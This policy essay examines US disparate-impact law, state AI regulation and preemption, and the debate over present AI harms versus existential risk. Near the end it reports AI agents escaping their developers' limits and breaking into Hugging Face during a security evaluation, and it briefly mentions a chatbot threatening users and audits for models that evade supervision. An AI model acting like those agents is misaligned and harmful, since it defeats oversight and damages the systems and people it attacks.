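To prove intentional discrimination, a plaintiff has to show that someone treated her worse because of her race, sex or other protected characteristic. When a trained model makes the decision, there may be no such person. The developer chose the data and the goal, and the model may have learned from them to use postcode as a stand-in for race. The plaintiff also usually can't see the data or the model before she sues, so a judge may throw out a claim of intent before she can get evidence for it. A disparate-impact claim can start from outcomes instead. If the judge lets it proceed, the court can make the company hand over its records, which may show that the model used race.

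The coalition's July letter calls intent "nearly impossible to prove", which is a little strong. Harbor Group, a rental company, and its software vendor settled a lawsuit over a chatbot that someone had configured to turn away people with housing vouchers. The intent to exclude them was clear enough, but federal housing law does not protect voucher holders, so the plaintiffs still had to argue disparate impact, claiming that the rule fell hardest on Black renters.

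Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, dispute the common view that algorithms make civil rights law harder to enforce. Because bias is easier to measure in software than in a recruiter, they think the real obstacle is that plaintiffs can't see the systems. If they are right, Wiley's demands for audits and disclosure would help plaintiffs more than a new liability rule would, provided the existing one survives.

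### The federal retreat

In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using disparate impact "to the maximum degree possible". In December the Justice Department repealed its rules against disparate impact in federally funded programmes without asking for public comment. The Education Department dropped its own rule in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

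In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, found that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's guidelines on disparate impact were unlawful. In a second opinion that month, it concluded that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act creates no disparate-impact liability, as Banks and colleagues note. By October the commission was close to withdrawing its guidelines on hiring practices, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

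The regulator also voted 2–1 in July to propose ending the annual reports in which larger employers count their workers by race and sex. Greene (2026), in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*, quotes the regulator's view that the reports are "unnecessary to enforce anti-discrimination laws". The reports cover employees but not applicants, so ending them would remove a sign of possible discrimination more than evidence that could prove it.

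How much this weakens the law depends on who can sue. Individuals can bring disparate-impact cases over jobs and housing themselves, which is why the Workday case continues. But since 2001 only the federal government has been able to enforce the Justice Department's rules for funded programmes, so now that those rules have been repealed, nobody can bring a case under them. The June opinions don't decide private plaintiffs' cases. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell advised employers that the Title VII opinion neither amends the statute nor binds courts. States can also act. In July 2025 Massachusetts obtained $2.5 million from Earnest, a student lender, over claims that its AI was more likely to refuse Black and Hispanic borrowers or offer them worse terms.

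#### The case against liability for effects

The government's central objection, which CBS News' *DOJ finds EEOC violated civil rights laws* quotes from the opinion, is that this kind of liability "tends to incent — and even coerce — employers to make race-based decisions". In the example above, an employer afraid of a lawsuit could select more people from group B because they belong to group B, which is also discrimination.

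Something like this happened in New Haven, Connecticut. The city threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because no Black candidate had scored high enough and it feared a disparate-impact suit. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled that the city had discriminated against the firefighters who passed.

In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the Office of Legal Counsel interprets Title VII in a way meant to avoid unconstitutional uses. That is narrower than declaring disparate-impact liability unconstitutional, as CBS News and Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) both reported it had done. The office also looks for evidence of an alternative that would be "equally effective" for the employer. On a strict reading of those words, even Upstart's small loss of accuracy might have been a sufficient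 defence.

Bains replies that the law has never required equal results. A plaintiff must show a significant disparity and then overcome the employer's justification, and Title VII bans quotas. New Haven lost because it had not properly checked whether its exam was job-related or whether a fairer one would have worked as well. In 2015 the Supreme Court upheld disparate impact in housing, while stressing that a statistical gap isn't enough. Burrows (2026), the former chair of the employment regulator, defends the doctrine on grounds of merit in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. Burrows says the legal test for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires, which protects qualified workers of every background.

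These replies answer the charge that the law requires racial balancing, but they are weaker against the charge that it tempts employers into it. Winning a lawsuit is expensive, and a nervous employer may not wait to find out whether its screen is defensible. Software makes the temptation easier to avoid because a developer can compare models before anyone applies, so nobody loses a promotion they have already earned. But the developer still has to compare the models' results by race, and it is unclear how much of that the present Supreme Court would allow. Bloomberg Government reported that the June opinion could complicate employers' decisions about whether to keep testing for bias, which Wiley's coalition wants to make compulsory.

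### From voluntary pledges to a fight over state law

Wiley first reacted to a federal AI policy on 21 July 2023, when AI companies promised the Biden administration that they would adopt safeguards. In the Leadership Conference's *AI Companies’ Voluntary Commitment to Implementing Safeguards Is Important First Step* (2023), she welcomed the promises but wanted legislation, pointing out that voluntary efforts had failed to keep consumers safe before.

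She was warmer about President Biden's executive order that October, which she called "a real step forward" because it gave real consideration to AI's effects on vulnerable groups. She still asked for a statute, which a president can't revoke. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

In May 2024 Schumer and three other senators published a "roadmap" for AI legislation, the product of the closed meetings that Wiley had attended. In The Leadership Conference's *AI Roadmap Reflects a Step Toward Bipartisanship*, she called it "a first small step" but complained that its "focus on promoting innovation and industry overshadows the real-world harms" that AI could cause. She didn't say that talk of extinction had crowded out discrimination, although Musk had raised the end of civilisation at the first of those meetings. Her statement also warned of harm that AI might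 do to that year's election.

The AI Civil Rights Act comes closest to her demands. Senator Ed Markey introduced it in September 2024 and again in December 2025, when Representative Yvette Clarke introduced it in the House. It would ban developers and deployers from offering or using algorithms that cause unjustified disparate impacts in important decisions. Independent auditors would check the systems before and after release, and individuals could sue. Wiley has named it as the kind of federal protection she wants.

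In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Leadership Conference and more than 50 other groups urged the Senate to remove the ban, and it did so by 99 votes to 1. The ban was unpopular, but senators who voted to remove it didn't necessarily support laws against algorithmic discrimination. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican who helped defeat the ban, has since drafted her own bill to preempt conflicting state laws.

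Trump tried another route on 11 December 2025, signing an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some of their federal broadband money. Wiley called this "bullying", The Leadership Conference reported, and said that her side would oppose any block on state and local laws as long as there were "no federal safeguards to speak of". She and other civil rights leaders also argued, in a statement published by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, that only an act of Congress can preempt state law.

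Her December sentence leaves open a deal in which Congress passes strong protections and preempts state laws. The July 2026 letter excludes such a deal, because it asks Congress to leave out "any preemption language".

#### The case for preemption

Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), a letter from dozens of free-market and industry groups, makes the opposing case for preempting state AI laws. States have introduced hundreds of AI bills, and complying with many different rules imposes costs that large companies can afford but startups often can't. A few big states could also end up setting policy for the whole country. The signatories include Neil Chilson, one of Wiley's opponents at the 2023 Senate hearing. They want only a temporary pause on state AI laws while Congress writes a national framework. Existing laws would continue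 to apply during the pause.

The cost to small companies is a fair concern. The assurance about existing laws is less convincing on discrimination, because the federal government has stopped enforcing the part of those laws that matters most for algorithms. Wiley's coalition also wants a national standard, but as a minimum that states can exceed.

More recent proposals would preempt less state law. The White House framework of March 2026 would stop states from regulating AI development but let them enforce general laws such as consumer protection, according to *Takeaways from the White House's Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026). In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would block state rules on model development for three years but leave states free to regulate how people use AI. A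 state could still regulate an employer's use of a screening tool. It is less clear whether a state could impose duties on the company that built the tool, and the coalition wants developers to be liable. The Democratic commission that received the coalition's letter in July had already rejected the draft.

#### Colorado

Colorado had gone further than any other state. Its 2024 AI Act required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Deployers also had to assess their systems, tell people when AI contributed to an important decision, and offer an appeal. The law still fell short of what Wiley's coalition wants because it did not let individuals sue.

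Colorado's AI Act was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, after a delay. On 9 April Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop it, according to Andy Jung of TechFreedom, writing for the Washington Legal Foundation. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to hold off enforcement, and within three days the court had blocked the Act entirely. State legislators then advanced a narrower replacement, which Jung expected the governor to sign. Because Colorado had already agreed to wait, the court's order is weak evidence of whether the Act was constitutional. But the case shows how quickly one company and a willing federal government can halt a state AI law, even though Congress has refused to preempt such laws.

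#### The summer of 2026 and after

On 5 August 2026 a Senate committee took up several technology bills, including privacy protections for users under 18. The Leadership Conference's *Civil Rights Advocates on Senate Commerce Committee Markup* (2026) called the session "a missed opportunity" and said that "guardrails absent civil rights protections are not meaningful guardrails". Taken literally, that would dismiss even a useful safety rule if it had nothing to do with discrimination. The sentence comes from a joint statement by eight groups, not from Wiley. She seems not to have responded publicly to the White House Accord of September 2026, in which AI companies made another set of voluntary commitments.

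### What the public says

The coalition's main evidence of public support is a poll it commissioned. *Support for Policies to Prevent AI Discrimination and Bias* (Voss, 2026) reports that 75% of US adults, including majorities of both Democrats (81%) and Republicans (72%), favour making companies prove that the AI they use in hiring, lending and housing decisions does not discriminate by race, gender or disability. It also reports that 66% favour testing systems for racial and gender bias before use.

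The pollster surveyed 1,000 adults online between 13 and 20 May 2026, plus 100 extra people from each of four minority groups, and gave a margin of error of 3.1 points. The respondents came from an opt-in panel, not a random sample, so the true uncertainty is larger. They were asked whether they favoured or opposed each proposal on a list, and the published question included no drawbacks or counterarguments. Few people will say they oppose a rule against discrimination when asked this way. Still, 53% were strongly in favour, and The Leadership Conference found more support among people who expect AI to help them (81%) than among those who expect it to harm them (73%).

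Support may well persist after people hear objections. CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, had people assess arguments for and against a related rule requiring companies to tell the government, on request, how they trained their decision-making AI. A majority found the argument about government overreach convincing, but 74% still favoured the rule, with nearly equal support among Republicans and Democrats.

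The 75% figure fits the coalition's demands only loosely, because respondents were backing a stricter rule than the disparate-impact doctrine that Wiley's coalition is trying to save. Under that rule, a company must prove from the start that its system does not discriminate, whereas in a disparate-impact case the plaintiff must first show an unequal effect.

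## Should present harms come before long-term risk? The arguments on each side

A poll on discrimination can't show whether Congress should deal with biased software or runaway AI first, because people can want protection from both. Wiley did not fully argue that question in 2023, but she and the other critics that year together gave four reasons for starting with present harms.

The simplest argument for putting present harms first is that they are certain. Police have jailed people over false face matches, whereas nobody knows whether AI will ever threaten humanity. Present harms also fall heavily on people with little power, who have trouble making themselves heard. Political attention is limited, so the time senators spend on extinction leaves less for hiring software. And AI companies may gain from talk of distant danger, because it makes their products sound powerful and draws regulators'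 attention to machines that don't exist yet.

Wiley relies most on the argument about power, for example when she described a "power differential" at Schumer's forum. She also appeals to certainty, but not consistently, since in her election testimony she asked Congress to act on a forecast. Her reported complaint that Musk grabbed the headlines is a version of the argument about attention. In the 2023 remarks quoted earlier, she does not say that companies gain from warnings of extinction. The "big tech interests" she criticised after Harris's speech were playing risks down.

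The argument about power holds even if the fear of extinction is justified. An executive who worries about the end of civilisation can get a meeting with senators, and a rejected tenant usually can't. But extinction would kill the tenant too, so this is a better reason for including her in the discussion than for excluding extinction from it. The appeal to certainty is weaker than it looks, because we know that some people have been hurt, but not how many or how much a given law would help them.

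### Who denied the danger and who only ranked it lower

Janet Haven, director of the research institute Data & Society, came closest to fully stating the claim that present harms should come first when she spoke at Schumer's December 2023 forum on doomsday scenarios. In *Written Statement of Janet Haven* (2023), she accepts that a possible doomsday "is, to be sure, a risk" and is important to take into account, but objects to putting it first. She told senators that hypothetical AI threats are "unprovable and unfalsifiable", unlike nuclear weapons, whose effects on people and cities politicians had already seen.

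The nuclear comparison holds only in part. Politicians had seen what two atomic bombs did, but they also took steps to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, which nobody had seen. Haven also gives an example that weakens the claim that the danger is "unfalsifiable". Researchers had tested whether generative AI could help create poisons and bioweapons, and she says this taught them how such a model might present an existential threat. If a test can show that, the danger is at least partly open to evidence.

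Wiley is more persuasive when she argues that the same rules would address both present harms and long-term risk. Mandatory testing and reporting would expose discrimination now and could also reveal new dangers later, such as AI hijacking critical infrastructure. A real option not to use a system that fails its tests would help with both too. On this argument, present harms come first because they are the practical place to start.

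Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, is known for showing that facial recognition works badly on dark-skinned faces. On a Center for Humane Technology podcast, she also argued that the most urgent risks are algorithmic bias, discrimination and the concentration of power in tech companies. This ranking doesn't imply that the other risks are imaginary.

In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna, of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender call the idea of machines going rogue and destroying humanity a "fantasy". They also accuse corporate labs of using "pseudoscientific" reports to misdirect regulators. They argue partly that language models don't understand text and can't reason, a claim that has become very hard to defend as the models have improved. Their argument also leaves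 out misuse, which can cause harm without a machine going rogue. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, cite a drug-design system that researchers easily repurposed to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons.

Wiley's position is closer to Haven's than to Hanna and Bender's. When AI companies made safety promises to President Biden in the summer of 2023, Hanna and Bender called the promises "toothless" and saw a hint of apocalyptic threats in them, while Wiley welcomed them as a first step and asked for legislation.

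### Do both problems have the same causes?

Jan Brauner and Alan Chan helped write the May 2023 statement on extinction and collect signatures for it. The most common objection they heard was that the statement distracted from present harms. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023), they call this a "false dichotomy" because they trace both problems to the same causes.

One cause is that developers don't know how to make AI systems reliably do what they intend. Brauner and Chan give the example of an American health system's algorithm that was supposed to direct care to the patients who needed it most, but used past spending as a stand-in for need. Because institutions had spent less on Black patients, the algorithm underestimated how ill they were, which nobody had intended. A far more capable system that optimized for the wrong stand-in could do far more damage, and people might not be able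 to stop it.

The other cause is competition without enough accountability. Microsoft rushed out its Bing chatbot, which then threatened and insulted users. The Dutch tax authority replaced human judgment with risk profiles in the name of efficiency, and wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud.

Brauner and Chan therefore propose measures meant to help with both problems:

- democratic oversight of the computing power and data that go into AI
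- independent audits of AI laboratories
- human oversight of critical decisions, and no lethal autonomous weapons
- more money for safety and for research on social impacts, much of it from outside the industry

The health example fits their theory well, but some discrimination does not. The rental chatbot that turned away people with housing vouchers did what someone had configured it to do, so better engineering would not have helped those renters. Haven argues more generally that a system can be perfectly aligned with a bad purpose, or with a company's profits at everyone else's expense.

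Discrimination and loss of control also need different audits. An audit for discrimination compares results between groups, while an audit for loss of control has to check whether a model evades supervision. Both require outsiders to have a legal right of access. These objections don't refute Brauner and Chan, who acknowledge that the two kinds of work sometimes differ and claim only that there is much room for cooperation.

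### How much should severity count?

Even an unlikely disaster can deserve attention if it would be bad enough. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes this case against a *Nature* editorial's call to stop talking about an AI doomsday and discuss today's risks. Its title sums up the rule that the bigger the possible disaster, the lower the bar for taking it seriously.

If AI has a one in 10,000 chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected loss is 800,000 lives, more than enough to justify some of a legislature's time. Many experts would put the chance much higher. In one survey of machine learning researchers, the median answer was a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to outcomes such as human extinction.

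The argument from severity has no force against Hanna and Bender, who put the chance of extinction at about zero. It is harder for Haven to dismiss, because he accepts that the risk exists. But multiplying a guessed probability by a very large harm still gives a guess, and to choose between two bills, Congress would need to know how much each one reduces the harm. Nobody has a good estimate of how much any law would lower the chance of extinction, while the effect of a bias audit is much easier to predict. At pymetrics, for example, testing each job separately would have exposed the positions that failed Black applicants, which didn't show up in the company's pooled figures. Severity is a good reason to keep extinction on the agenda, but it doesn't show that any particular bill about extinction should go ahead of the AI Civil Rights Act.

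### Does talk of extinction crowd out other concerns?

The best evidence on individuals comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three experiments with 10,800 people. The researchers recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

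Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely AI was to cause it within ten years, and how great the impact would be. The table shows how the existential headlines affected the main ratings. An asterisk marks effects that stayed statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses.

| Rating | Scale | Earlier study | Study 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
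| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* (Study 1) | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* (Study 1) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | +0.36 (Study 2) | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | −0.42 (Study 2) | +0.11 |

The headlines made people more worried about existential harm and, if anything, slightly more worried about immediate harm. The only sign of distraction is the 0.42 drop in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051) and did not recur in the larger Study 3. People in Study 3 also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) point out that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, and that concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental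 health. Most people therefore seem to worry less about extinction than about more ordinary problems.

Survey participants could give both kinds of harm a high rating without having to choose between them, but a Senate committee that holds a hearing on one subject has less time for another. Schumer chose whom to invite to his forum, and survey responses to five headlines are weak evidence about choices like that. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as if it were human, makes the same distinction. It says the experiments are evidence against a simple theory that individuals get distracted, but leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

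The evidence about politicians is thinner. Swoboda and colleagues note that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models, and that Biden's executive order covered bias and fraud. They also cite a 2023 analysis that used search trends and continued funding for AI ethics groups to argue that interest in present harms had held steady or grown. But that interest might have grown faster without competition from long-term risk. The team is not neutral, since one member works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development. They concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing bias from training data might do nothing to prevent extinction.

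They also doubt that the warnings serve companies. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the alarm. They point out that tobacco and energy companies usually played down their products' dangers. Brauner and Chan add that most people who signed the extinction statement were academics outside industry. These replies make it unlikely that companies invented the danger as a sales pitch, but a company can still benefit from a warning that others sincerely believe. Wiley noticed on CNN that many guests who favoured regulation in general disliked the European Union's version. One would expect this if companies preferred to discuss rules that are still far off, though she did not draw that conclusion.

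Since 2023, the main setbacks for Wiley's proposals have come from officials who object to disparate impact and business groups that object to state regulation. People who wanted Congress to work on extinction instead had little to do with these setbacks. Musk is an exception, because he warned senators about the end of civilisation and less than three years later his company xAI sued to stop Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination. His case shows that someone can warn of the distant danger and also fight regulation of the present one, though it doesn't show that the warning was a cover.

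### Two tests of the word "speculative"

Putting present harms first requires distinguishing documented harms from speculative ones. Wiley's own forecast about the 2024 elections is a good test of that distinction because it drew on a long record of voter suppression. She predicted that old false stories about elections would return and that AI could "turbocharge" their volume and spread.

Wiley was right about the false stories. *Don't Panic (Yet)*, a review of the evidence by Simon and Altay (2025), describes an American campaign full of false claims about vote counting, postal ballots and voting machines. But AI had a small part in spreading them. About 6% of the false claims that the News Literacy Project tracked in the US involved AI. Meta reported that AI accounted for less than 1% of fact-checked misinformation on its platforms worldwide, and researchers at the Alan Turing Institute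 confirmed 16 viral cases involving AI in the British general election.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in elections around the world for the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. In 39 of them, nobody was trying to deceive anyone. For each of the other 39, they estimated that making a similar fake without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. This supports Neil Chilson's Senate testimony, given alongside Wiley, that liars already had cheap tools.

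The incident closest to her fears was a robocall before the New Hampshire primary that imitated Biden's voice and told people not to vote. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that a street magician made the recording in 20 minutes for $1, and that nobody repeated the stunt. Kapoor and Narayanan think a human impersonator could have made it about as easily. In Canada the next year, Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025) found in *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* that 5.9% of election images on three platforms were deepfakes, but that harmful ones drew only 0.1% of views on X.

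The evidence against her forecast is incomplete. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* warns that there is too little data to declare 2024 a false alarm. Simon and Altay also want much better data, and they rule out strong effects but not subtle ones. The figures above cover whole electorates or platforms, so they could miss a campaign aimed at Black or Latino voters, which is what worried Wiley most. Still, the large increase she warned of did not appear on her timetable, even though her forecast extended a well-documented pattern of harm.

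Simon and Altay go further and argue that alarm about AI distracts from older threats such as voter disenfranchisement. They use the distraction argument against a danger that civil rights groups themselves raised. Their criticism doesn't apply to Wiley herself, because she devoted a whole section of her testimony to state laws that make voting harder.

The second test is loss of control. In 2023, Haven listed a machine that "finds and attacks vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure" among the thought experiments. But according to the independent evaluator METR, about 700 OpenAI agents joined in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation in July 2026. Hugging Face is not a power grid, and extinction from such attacks is still a forecast. But AI agents have now been documented escaping their developers' limits and attacking a real target,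 so anyone who ranks dangers by their track record has to rank this one higher than before.

### Allies and old quarrels in 2026

By 2026, some groups on each side were working together. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that campaigns on AI safety, and Data & Society, Haven's institute, both signed the July letter from the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights to the House Democrats' AI commission. The letter never mentions extinction or loss of control. The safety group's signature is evidence of cooperation on the civil rights agenda, but not of agreement about which danger is worse.

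Both sides have reason to oppose preemption, since a broad federal ban could override state rules on both discrimination and catastrophic risk. A narrower ban could divide the two sides. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would have blocked only state rules on developing models, which matter most to people worried about loss of control. Wiley's coalition could have accepted that, but it opposed all preemption. It has its own reason to oppose even a narrow ban, because it wants developers to be liable for discrimination.

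The Center for Civil Rights and Technology, which Wiley's coalition runs, has also moved towards some of the safety camp's concerns. At its convening in May 2026, its vice president, Alejandra Montoya-Boyer, called for bans on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. According to Hendrix, she noted that some AI companies had named the same two uses. Brauner and Chan had asked for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons three years earlier. Civil rights groups have long opposed surveillance of the communities they represent, so the call for a surveillance ban is less of a change than the call for a weapons ban, which goes well beyond hiring and lending.

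In *AI May Threaten Humanity One Day*, Mollenkamp and Amistoso (2026) still contrast present harms with long-term risk. They set that September's meetings on existential risk against the data centres that, they write, already threaten the environment in many Black and Brown communities. The harm they describe comes from building AI rather than from biased decisions, so "present harms" now covers more than it did in most of Wiley's 2023 remarks. It may also give the two camps another common interest, because Brauner and Chan want governments to oversee the same growth in computing power that strains local electricity supplies.

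The ACLU of New Jersey's *Artificial Intelligence Threatens Our Civil Rights* (2026) makes almost the same complaint about companies. It warns that when companies stress the "world-ending potential of their own products", people may lose sight of how AI deepens inequality today. One of its examples is a New Jersey town that reportedly spent almost $60,000 of opioid settlement money on automated licence plate readers. The seven essays that Akinwumi and colleagues wrote for the Center the same month cover jobs, disability, data centres, immigration surveillance, Latino civil rights, state law and voting, and none is about loss of control.
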